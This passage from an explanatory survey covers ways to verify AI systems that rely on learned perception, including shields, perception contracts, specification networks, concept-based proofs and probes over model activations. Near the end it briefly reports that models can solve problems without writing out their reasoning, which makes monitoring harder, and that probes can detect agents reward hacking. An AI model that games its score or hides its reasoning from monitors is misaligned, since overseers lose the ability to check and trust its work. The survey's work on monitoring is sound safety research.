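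| State added to the set | Safe actions in that state | Actions the shield still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Far left, heading straight | straight, right | straight, right |
| Far left, heading left | right | right |
| Far left, heading right | straight, left | none |

An aircraft at the left edge that is heading left has to turn right at once, but one that has already turned right would rotate too far if it did so again. No action is safe in all three states, even though the detector identifies the aircraft's position exactly. Higher coverage means larger sets, and adding a state to a set can rule out safe actions but never add any.

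The experiment used a simulated wheeled robot with a camera in place of the aircraft. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images and set aside 825 of them (15%) for calibration. They tried coverages of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 with risk thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and computed the chances of failing and of getting stuck for runs of up to 30 steps. By the simple rule above, the cut-off for a coverage of 0.995 would be the fourth-lowest of 825 values, so it would depend on only a few images. With higher coverage, the aircraft left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. At 0.95 it rarely got stuck, and it completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that used the detector's best guess. At 0.99 and 0.995 it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

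Scarbro and colleagues prove their bound only for perfect perception, so for imperfect perception there are promising experimental results but no guarantee. They explain that the calibration images come from an aircraft moving at random without a shield. A shielded aircraft visits a different mix of states, so the coverage may not hold. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating, and repeating the process, but they have not shown that this works.

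Even the guarantee they hope to prove is modest. At the chosen coverage, an allowed action would leave the risk below λ, provided perception is perfect from then on. The strictest threshold in the experiment was λ = 0.1, which gives a bound of 96% on the risk over 30 steps, even with a perfect detector.

### Shields that track a belief

A conformal set doesn't record how probable each of its states is, so a state with a probability of 0.49 is included in the same way as one that barely made the cut-off. The set also depends only on the latest image, even if the previous ten all showed the aircraft near the centre line.

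*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps both kinds of information. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a Markov decision process in which the controller receives readings instead of the true state. The controller uses these readings and its past actions to maintain a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action, the model predicts how the belief shifts. After each reading, the program updates the belief with Bayes' rule by multiplying each state's probability by the chance of getting that reading in that state, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

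The update requires the detector's error rates, such as how often it reports "clear" when a pedestrian is present. Engineers can only estimate these from data. If a detector missed the pedestrian in 4 of 200 test images, its miss rate is probably near 2%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Scarbro and Mangal put the whole interval into the model instead of the 2%, hence "interval" in the name. The shield then tracks a range of beliefs consistent with the readings so far and allows an action only if it passes the test for the worst belief in the range.

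Their worked example has two states, which can stand for "clear" and "pedestrian". At the start, the belief in "clear" lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports "clear" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the road is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if there is a pedestrian. Now it reports "clear". The most pessimistic combination gives

`0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.54`

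and the most optimistic gives 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. If driving on is safe only on a clear road, and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it blocks the action. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would have arrived at a belief of 0.73 and let the car go.

After several readings, the exact set of possible beliefs has too many corners for a computer to track. The program therefore stores only the lowest and highest values for each state, which it finds by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The resulting *envelope* contains every possible belief and some impossible ones. The extra beliefs can make the shield block a safe action, but they never make it allow an action that the exact set would have ruled out.

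### What the interval shield guarantees

This time there is a proof for imperfect perception. Let β be the probability that the shield requires, 0.6 in the example. Let γ be the lowest probability that an action remains safe for one step when a shield with perfect perception would have allowed it. Then

`with confidence c: probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ (βγ)^H`

The confidence c is the probability that the test images are representative enough for every interval to contain the true error rate. (Scarbro and Mangal write λ for this confidence, which is unrelated to the risk threshold λ above.) Because all the intervals have to hold at once, each has to be very reliable. With 16 states and 16 possible readings there are 256 intervals, and an overall confidence of 95% allows each one to fail only about once in 5,000 data sets, unless engineers can assume more about how the errors are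 related. Making the intervals this reliable requires widening them, which makes the shield more cautious.

The theorem also assumes that the model of actions is exact, the number of states is finite, the run starts in the safe set, and the error rates in use lie within the intervals. But it avoids the problem that stopped the conformal proof, because the chance of a misreading *in a given state* doesn't change when the shield steers the aircraft into some states more often than others. That chance does change in fog, and whether measured rates still hold under such a distribution shift is a question for later.

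Like the λ bound, this one shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. In a taxiing task with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, it guarantees at least a 36% chance of staying safe, while the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of simulated runs. To guarantee 99% over the same 20 steps, β would have to be 0.9995, and a shield that strict would probably block almost everything.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on four tasks, with 200 simulated runs for each setting. In TaxiNet an aircraft follows a runway's centre line, and the detector's error rates come from real perception data. In Obstacle a robot crosses a grid and receives only three different readings for 50 states. In CartPole a cart must balance a pole, and in Refuel a vehicle moving on a grid can run out of fuel. For each shield, the table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, at the setting with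 the fewest failures. The rest finished safely.

| Task (states / possible readings) | Latest reading only | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (16 / 16) | 8.5 / 91.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 21.5 |
| Obstacle (50 / 3) | 1 / 99 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 5.5 / 80.5 |
| CartPole (82 / 82) | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | too slow |
| Refuel (344 / 29) | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | too slow |

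The "single belief" shield uses one estimate for each error rate instead of an interval. The "sampled beliefs" shield checks a few hundred possible beliefs instead of computing the envelope, so it can miss the worst one, and the theorem does not cover this shield.

The envelope reduced failures by 10 percentage points compared with a single belief in both tasks where it could run. In TaxiNet it also finished slightly more runs safely, 53% against 49%. In Obstacle it finished fewer than half as many safely as the single belief did, because most runs got stuck. In CartPole a single reading almost identifies the state, and the choice of shield made no real difference. The envelope was too slow for CartPole and Refuel, so the method with the proof worked only on the two smallest problems, and modelling a street would take far more than 344 states.

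A low failure rate can also be misleading. In TaxiNet, the shield that used only the latest reading failed in 8.5% of runs, far fewer than the others, but it got stuck in all the rest. The ranking changes if the aim is to finish safely. In Refuel, the same crude shield with a looser setting finished 97% of runs safely, far more than any other shield, and never got stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the perception data from the earlier study. With a coverage of 0.995, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished 2%. With a coverage of 0.95, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single-belief shield finished the most runs, 38%. None of these failure rates would be acceptable in an aircraft. The comparison suggests that a shield gains a good deal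 by using probabilities and earlier readings, but it covers only one task and a detector that often confused neighbouring states.

### Perception contracts

The methods so far take the detector's errors as they are and restrict the actions. Engineers can also start from the controller and work out how much detector error it can tolerate. Suppose a car brakes when its estimate of the distance to the crossing falls below 30 metres, and it needs 24 metres to stop. If the detector overestimates the distance by r metres, braking starts when the true distance is 30 − r metres, so the car stops in time as long as r is at most 6 (ignoring the distance it covers between readings). An underestimate only makes the car brake early. A tester can check that the detector never overestimates by more than 6 metres near the crossing without knowing how the brakes work.

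A *perception contract* is the general form of this requirement. It is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. R, g and f are the safe set, the controller and the next-state function from the first section, h is a real detector in place of the perfect observer, and e stands for conditions such as light and weather. M has to satisfy two requirements:

- Conformance: for every x in R and every e in a stated range, the reading h(x, e) is in M(x).
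- Correctness: for every x in R and every reading y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.

If both hold, a car that starts in R stays there even though its detector is imperfect. Correctness involves only the controller and the model of the car, so a program can prove it without any images. Conformance is the grounding premise that every proof of this kind needs, stated so that it allows some error. A larger M makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder, because the controller has to tolerate more error.

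*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes one way to find a suitable M. The method uses data from the detector to set the centre of M(x) for each state, then analyses the control program to find how large the set can be while the vehicle stays safe. Tests measure how often real readings fall inside the set. Scarbro and colleagues object that such tests give no formal bound on how often the detector's readings will fall inside it.

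Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, do use a statistical bound. If a fraction p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, the true rate p satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

`p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )`

To be 99% confident that the true rate is at most one percentage point lower than the measured one, an engineer needs about 23,000 samples. The formula holds only for a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so strictly the final measurement would need a fresh set. The engineer also chooses the sampling distribution, and the bound covers only conditions drawn from it.

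Li and colleagues' main contribution is an algorithm that searches for the conditions under which a system is safe. If it can't prove safety for a range of conditions, it divides the range and tries again until it has either a proof or a counterexample. They applied it to a system that lands an aircraft by camera from 2,300 metres out, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. For both, they found conditions under which the contract establishes safety. For the landing system, they also found conditions, such as a low sun, under which it could miss its safe approach. Knowing these conditions is arguably more useful than knowing a single error rate, because an operator can decide not to land by camera when the sun is low.

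*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs and proves safety for that model. It then uses data from the setting where the system will operate to check whether the guarantee still holds there.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* inverts the contract to correct errors on the road, where the car doesn't know the true state x that M(x) requires. Given a reading, a second network estimates which true states could have produced it, and the car acts as if it were in the riskiest of them. Unlike a conformal shield, this method always yields an action, but it needs the extra assumption that an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for the distance to the car in front, since braking hard enough for 10 metres is also enough for 20. It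 is doubtful for steering, since a sharp right turn may save a car at the left edge of its lane but take one near the right edge off the road.

The tests used a simulated cruise control with three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of which were deliberately severe fog and rain. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With the real detectors, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those trips by an average of 2.8%, so it didn't achieve safety by simply keeping the car stopped.

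In the remaining 12, the logs showed that the true state was sometimes missing from the states the second network proposed. The theorem requires the proposed states to always include the true one, but on test data they included it 91.2% of the time.

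## Third view: another trained network can define the concept

Advocates of the third view use a second trained network to represent the concept in the formula. The earlier methods leave the concept out of the proof, since a hard layer only relates one output to another and a shield works with a measured error rate. With the second network in the formula, a verifier (a program that proves facts about neural networks) can show that the driving network brakes whenever the second network classifies an image as containing a stop sign. The proof covers every possible image, not just those collected for testing.

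### What a verifier proves

A verifier takes a trained network, a constraint on its inputs and a constraint on its outputs. It tries to prove that every input satisfying the first constraint produces an output satisfying the second. There are usually infinitely many such inputs, so it has to analyze whole ranges of them at once.

In this example, a tiny braking network has one input, the distance d to an obstacle in metres, and one hidden neuron, h = max(0, 20 − d). It outputs a braking force of 0.5h. The claim is that the force is at least 5 whenever d is between 0 and 10. The proof takes three steps. For those distances, 20 − d lies between 10 and 20, so h does too, and the force therefore lies between 5 and 10.

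In larger networks, bounds calculated this way can be too loose because the method doesn't track which neurons depend on the same input. For example, if a network subtracts one neuron from an identical one, the result is always 0, but a verifier that uses only each neuron's range of 0 to 10 calculates that the difference lies between −10 and 10. The verifier can then split the input range in half, calculate new bounds for each half, and repeat until the bounds are tight enough or it finds a counterexample.

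*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 such tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with splitting. The organisers also had to deal with rounding, because many verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds at every step. An input close to the boundary of a property can therefore violate it in one piece of software and satisfy it in another. Proofs from these verifiers assume that rounding doesn't affect whether the property holds.

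### Inputs that already have names

Verification is most convincing when each input is a named measurement. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have built a version in which neural networks choose the advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The networks receive the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. One property that verifiers check is that if the other aircraft is close (between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away), almost straight ahead (within 0.06 radians) and flying towards this one, the advice is not "clear of conflict".

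The meaning of the "distance" input is clear because engineers connected it to an instrument that measures distance. The instrument can be wrong, but the engineers know how to test it. The networks are still among the competition's benchmarks.

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from credit scoring, the requirement that a credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50. If age is the third input, the verifier needs the constraint `x₃ ≤ 50` and a condition that the decision stays the same. Strictly, "younger than 50" means `x₃ < 50`, so translation can easily change a requirement even when the grounding is perfect. Some definitions of fairness also fit this pattern, though whether they capture what people mean by the word is a separate dispute.

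For a camera, the named inputs are pixels. The most common property for images is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same output for every image in a small box around one photograph:

`if no pixel of x differs from x* by more than ε, then f(x) = f(x*)`

Here x* is the photograph and ε is a small number. The box is useful against tampering, but it doesn't correspond to a concept. If the sign moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along its edge change from red to sky, so the new image is outside any small box even though it shows the same sign. A box large enough to include every stop sign would include almost every other image too.

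### A network in place of a definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the obstacle that Seshia and colleagues described for images of people: nobody can write "stop sign" as a formula over pixels. They propose training a second network g for the single task of recognising stop signs, and using it inside the specification. They call g a *specification network*. If f is the network that drives the car, the requirement becomes

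`g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate`

Both networks receive the same image x. To a verifier this is an ordinary constraint on inputs and outputs, only with two networks in place of one. The proof then works as follows:

1. The program gives every neuron in both networks a variable and writes its calculation as a constraint. For a neuron of the kind in the braking example, the constraint is that its output is 0 if its weighted input is negative, and otherwise equals that input.
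2. It adds the opposite of the requirement, namely that g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate".
3. It passes all the constraints to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy them together.

If no such values exist, the requirement holds for every image. If the solver finds some, the values of the input variables form an image that g classifies as a stop sign but for which f would not slow down. Xie and colleagues built this on an existing verifier, Marabou. They had to extend its input language and add some bookkeeping, but they hardly changed the solver.

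They suggest that developers could train their own specification networks, researchers and companies could share them in public collections, or regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them as reference standards.

The experiments did not involve driving. Xie and colleagues used classifiers for handwritten digits and for ten kinds of German traffic sign, and tested three properties:

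- If g recognises an image as belonging to a certain class, f assigns it to that class.
- If an image resembles the training data and f assigns it to a certain class, f does so with high confidence.
- Two networks with different architectures give nearly the same outputs.

The second property uses a specification network to define a concept other than an object. The network g is an autoencoder, which is trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so "resembles the training data" is defined as a small difference between x and g(x).

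Of the 2,200 verification tasks, 50 ended in a proof, and these were all the tasks for the first property on traffic signs. One digit task for that property ran out of time, and every other task produced a counterexample. Xie and colleagues point out that they had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties. For the second property, the autoencoder made the counterexamples more useful because they resembled real digits. When the researchers removed it, the solver returned images that looked like random noise, from which a developer can learn little.

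The 50 proofs are harder to interpret. They establish that f agrees with g on every possible image, including noise, which is surprising for two separately trained networks. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of the images, which were 16 pixels wide. But the property would also be true of any f if the specification network never recognised anything, because the left side would always be false. The paper doesn't report how accurate the specification networks were, so the proofs alone can't rule this out.

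### What the proof says about real signs

A proof of the stop-sign formula establishes that the images g recognises are a subset of the images for which f brakes. To learn anything about real signs, one also needs to know how many of them g recognises. Suppose tests show that it recognises 98%:

`P(f brakes | real sign) ≥ P(g outputs yes | real sign) = 0.98`

Of 10,000 real signs, g recognises 9,800, and the proof guarantees that f brakes for those but not for the other 200. If g misses a sign covered in snow, the formula holds for that image whatever the car does, just as the car's rule held for the woman in the dark coat.

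Because f brakes for everything g recognises, running g in the car as a second detector would never catch a sign that f had missed.

False positives matter too. If g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the formula requires f to brake for the balloon. Developers could raise the 98% recognition rate by making g less strict, but f would then have to brake for more things that aren't signs. In the extreme case, if g always outputs "yes", it recognises 100% of signs, but f must always brake to satisfy the formula.

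Unlike a direct test of f, the proof covers every image that g recognises, including one that an attacker has altered to confuse f. The proof isn't needed to estimate f's average accuracy, because measuring g's 98% takes a set of labelled signs, and developers could show the same images to f directly. If the proof holds, f would score at least as well as g. The proof also saves labels when many networks have to meet the same standard. A testing body could measure g once on a very large sample, and every manufacturer could then prove each new version of its driving network against g without collecting more signs.

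Xie and colleagues recommend giving g a different architecture from f, and they call it "crucial" to train g on different data, because two networks trained on the same data are likely to fail on the same images. If neither recognises signs covered in snow, the solver finds no conflict between them and the proof succeeds. If g recognises such signs and f does not, the solver can find an image on which their outputs differ, and the developers discover the problem. Different data makes this more likely but can't ensure it, because two collections of summer photographs will both lack snow.

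### Scale and a common language

The sign networks in the first property had 36 and 15 hidden neurons. Each neuron can be on or off, which gives 2⁵¹ combinations, more than two quadrillion, though a good solver rules out most without checking each one. A car's camera produces far more than 256 pixels, and the car's networks have far more than 51 neurons. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) concludes that solver-based methods like this can't handle inputs and networks of realistic size. Verifiers have succeeded on much larger networks, but usually for a small box around one input, whereas the stop-sign formula covers all images.

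Software support has improved. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, allowed only one network per query, so anyone using a specification network had to merge it with the driving network into a single file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the verifier then analyses a different file from the one that runs in the product. Their new version allows several networks in one query and defines precisely what each query means. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in this version.

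Neider also co-wrote the 2026 research agenda by Zheng and colleagues, which cites specification networks as one way to state properties that involve both neural and symbolic components. Zheng and colleagues advise against trying to verify a whole large model, and would concentrate proofs on smaller components for which engineers can state precisely what "correct" means. Nobody can state precisely what g should recognise, so it is probably not such a component.

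### Concepts defined by captions

Training a separate specification network for every concept would be slow. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one existing vision-language model, CLIP, for all of them. CLIP is trained on images and their captions. It converts both into vectors, lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows, and training makes the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To define "metallic", Mangal and colleagues write several captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and average their vectors. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and this average. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

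Their specification language, Con_spec, compares strengths. The formula

`predict(truck) → wheels > ears`

requires that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", the image matches "wheels" better than "ears". In two dimensions, if the arrow for "wheels" is (1, 0), the arrow for "ears" is (0, 1) and the image is (3, 1), the strengths are about 0.95 and 0.32, and the formula holds. It does not require the image to show any wheels. A picture of an empty car park might also match "wheels" better than "ears".

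Mangal and colleagues checked a ResNet18 classifier, which has its own vectors, so they trained a linear map from those vectors to CLIP's. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified the original image correctly. When CLIP's classifier received the mapped ResNet18 vector instead, it also output "ship". The map had carried ResNet18's error into the vectors that were supposed to define the concepts.

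Mangal and colleagues formulated 522 comparisons that should hold across 10 classes and 18 concepts, such as `wheels > wings` for trucks. Most of them held for most test images, though comparisons involving "text" often failed. They were harder to prove formally. The proofs start from the classifier's internal vector instead of the pixels, which leaves only linear constraints that a solver can handle in seconds. But someone has to specify which vectors a proof must cover. Mangal and colleagues used a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each of the vector's 512 numbers across the images in a class. Such a box also contains mixtures that no photograph would produce, for example the first number from one truck with the second from another.

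Many comparisons failed over these boxes, often because of unrealistic vectors. Smaller boxes, each covering trucks that the classifier processes in a similar way, had fewer and milder violations. Three of the small boxes had none, but each of these contained exactly one vector. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible even for large models, but that the properties hold only in small regions.

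### Requests in plain English

Elboher and colleagues use trained models to write the specification itself. A user provides a photograph and a request such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and picks one of nine actions, such as removing something, adding noise or changing the brightness. A second model, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the object in the photograph. An ordinary verifier then checks whether the classification can change when the pixels in the box change in the requested way.

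The language models GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the object correctly in 85–98% of requests and the action in 95–100%. This task is relatively easy because the models only had to name an object and choose an action from a short list. For comparison, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates requirements into full temporal logic, matched the meaning of the reference formula in 28% of cases.

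Finding the object was much harder. The researchers tested the detector with two phrasings for the object and two confidence thresholds, then judged by hand whether each box was in the right place.

| Phrase given to the detector | Confidence threshold | Correct boxes in bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed ("the left cat") | Low | 55% |
| Detailed ("the left cat") | High | 23% |
| Object name only ("cat") | Low | 55% |
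| Object name only ("cat") | High | 38% |
| At least one of the four | | 83% |

On credit data the same step was correct every time, since the program only had to look up the column containing the applicant's age. The requests were about equally easy to parse in both cases, so the difference comes from the grounding problem, in this case having to find a beak.

Elboher and colleagues regard the 83% as a sign of what better detection could achieve. To reach it, a system would have to identify which of the four boxes to trust, and the detector's output doesn't provide that information.

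As a safeguard, the program shows the user the box before the verifier starts. If the user rejects it, the result is UNKNOWN and there is no proof. With an attentive user, a wrong box therefore produces no answer rather than a misleading one. In effect, a person grounds the symbol one image at a time. This could suit an auditor who wants to examine a few dozen cases, but not a car that has to detect pedestrians several times a second.

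The user also approves only the position of the box. The published algorithm doesn't ask the user to confirm the action, so the box would look fine even if the language model chose "add noise" when the user meant "remove". The property is weaker than the request because it requires the classification to stay the *same* when the beak disappears, while the user asked for it to be *correct*. The bird classifier in the study was right about 75% of the time, so a proof could easily show that it would keep misclassifying a sparrow as a finch. Even a correct answer applies only to that one photograph.

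### Verified regions and what they contain

The unrealistic vectors that troubled Mangal and colleagues are a greater problem for text. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks, and users can phrase that question in endless ways. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, discuss how to prove that a classifier recognises such questions. A program called an embedding converts each sentence into a vector. A verifier then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a region around a known question's vector.

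With images, every point in the region is an image, even if it looks like noise, but with text, most points correspond to no sentence. Nor can one invert the embedding to see what a region contains. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the *embedding gap*, and it can undermine a proof in two ways.

Smaller regions are easier to verify, but fewer new sentences fall inside them. A classifier can therefore have a high rate of verified regions even though the proofs cover hardly any of the questions users would type.

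The region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues use Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result is "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence's vector lies inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

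Their remedy is to generate many rephrasings of a question, convert them into vectors, and use a box around those vectors as the region, rotating the box to fit more tightly. In their experiments, these regions were easier to verify than simple ones and contained more unseen sentences with the right meaning. Training the classifier on rephrasings from the regions helped further. They also propose that researchers publish how often sentences with a different meaning fall inside verified regions, alongside the share of regions verified. This is the kind of measured error rate the second view relies on, but it applies to the specification instead of the detector.

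### Rules in metres

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for a related problem. Engineers think in metres and seconds, but they usually rescale a network's inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. One program proves facts about the car, another proves facts about the network, and neither is suited to proving that the two sets of facts fit together. Their language, also called Vehicle, lets an engineer write the rule once in ordinary units, together with the rescaling, and translates it for each program.

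Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line, and a small network steers using the current and previous readings. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. The proof has three parts:

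1. If the steering satisfies a certain rule, the car stays on the road.
2. If the network satisfies a rescaled version of that rule, the steering satisfies the original.
3. The network satisfies the rescaled version.

The rule requires the steering output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading to lie between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre (half the road's width plus the sensor error). The rescaling turns a reading x into (x + 4) / 8, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and the limits of −1.25 and 1.25 become 2.75 and 5.25. An engineer writing these numbers by hand could easily get one wrong and probably not notice on rereading. Vehicle calculates them, passes them to Marabou for the third part, and exports the verified rule to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, where Daggitt and colleagues proved the first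 part. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so that Agda rejects the proof if someone retrains the network.

The result is a complete proof from the network to the road, but it still relies on an assumption about the sensor, stated explicitly as an error limit of 0.25 metres. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the approach doesn't transfer easily to vision or language, where nobody has a clear definition of a correct answer. Vehicle allows several networks in one rule, so an engineer could use it to write the stop-sign formula. But no formula like (x + 4) / 8 converts "stop sign" into pixel values, and the engineer would still have to supply g.

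## Fourth view: rules can be applied to concepts found inside a network

Training a specification network for every concept takes a lot of work, and advocates of the fourth view think much of it is unnecessary. A large language model can already continue a threatening letter in a threatening tone, so its internal computation must differ between threats and other text. If engineers can find that difference, a rule about threats can refer to it directly, and they don't have to train a second network from scratch to recognize threats.

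The difference should show up in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A language model splits text into tokens, each about the length of a short word, and passes them through a few dozen layers. Each layer produces several thousand numbers for each token. None of these numbers has a name, so researchers use concept bottleneck models, probes and sparse autoencoders to attach names accurately enough for rules to use.

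### Evidence that the concepts are already there

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and used a tool to translate the model's activations into text. At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the translation mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the translation, converted the edited text back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in that direction. This worked about half the time, and when it did, the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The effect of the edit shows that the model uses this representation to choose its words.

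Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which applies a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. In preliminary tests, the lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors did.

Advocates also argue that rules applied to a model's text will miss more and more of its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes down.

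None of this shows that a model's concepts have the boundaries a rule's author intends. For example, a model's concept of a threat could work well for predicting text and still include stern tax reminders.

### Concept bottleneck models

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe concept bottleneck models as having two parts. The first turns an image into a short list of named concepts, and the second, often a weighted sum, turns the concepts into an answer. The design resembles DeepProbLog's, except that the second part is usually learned in training instead of being a fixed rule. As with DeepProbLog, engineers can trace an answer back to its concepts, and a rule can refer to the concepts by name.

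In the original design, people choose the concept names in advance and label every training image with them. A variant that needs less human labeling takes the labels from an existing vision-language model. Marra and colleagues point out that this variant can inherit that model's errors along with its knowledge.

Concepts learned without labels have no names, so someone has to match them to human concepts afterwards. A standard algorithm can find the best one-to-one pairing, but the pairing is exact only if each learned concept corresponds to a single human concept. If one output responds to pedestrians in daylight and to red lights at night, neither "pedestrian" nor "red light" describes it correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often learn such unintended concepts, a form of reasoning shortcut, even with the usual remedies.

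Even when the labels are accurate, the output for one concept can carry information about something else, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a driving model has outputs for `pedestrian` and `red_light` but none for ambulances, and the drivers in its training data stopped for all three. The model could learn to output 0.02 for `red_light` on an empty road and 0.2 when an ambulance approaches. Both round to "no red light", so the rounded output matches every label. But the second part can learn to stop whenever the output exceeds 0.1. The car would then stop for ambulances, and an engineer tracing the decision would find `red_light` as the cause.

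Rounding each output to 0 or 1 before it reaches the second part prevents this leakage. It often reduces accuracy somewhat, because the model can no longer use information outside its vocabulary. A rule applied to the rounded symbols would be unaffected in this example, but a probabilistic shield would treat the 0.2 as a one-in-five chance of a red light.

### Probes

Developers rarely build large language models with a bottleneck, so researchers look for concepts after training. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Training a probe does not change the model.

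The simplest probe needs two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. The researcher records the activations for both sets and subtracts the averages:

`v = average(activations for threats) − average(activations for other text)`

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two threats give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless sentences give (0, 2) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so v is (3, −1). To score a new activation, the probe multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in v and adds the results. The point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 1.5), scores 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, which can serve as the threshold. A new sentence with the activation (4, 2) scores 12 − 2 = 10, so the probe classifies it as a threat. Other probes learn the boundary by training, and some use a small neural network instead of a straight line.

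The probe's name comes from the label on the first set of texts. If most of the threats in that set mention money, v will partly point towards money, but the probe will still be called "threat". Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, regard this as the main weakness of existing monitors. They argue that a probe trained on a broad collection of hate speech will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, because both mention ethnic groups. They trained a classifier on whole phishing dialogues, in which a model helps write messages that trick people into revealing information. The classifier flagged 35% of harmless dialogues on related subjects.

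A probe can also detect something that the model represents but doesn't use. Interventions like the rhyme experiment are valuable because they test whether the model uses it. This is less of a problem for a monitor than for an explanation, because a monitor can rely on a signal that only correlates with the behavior it is meant to detect, as long as the correlation holds where the monitor is used.

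Probes may work even for fairly abstract concepts. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when AI agents game their score instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* works the other way round. It first finds a large set of recurring patterns in a model's activations, without labels, and people name them afterwards. Each pattern, called a feature, has a direction d in the space of activations. The autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of a few features at different strengths:

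`h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …`

A common version minimises the approximation error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty makes most strengths zero for any given token, so people can more easily see what the texts that activate a feature have in common.

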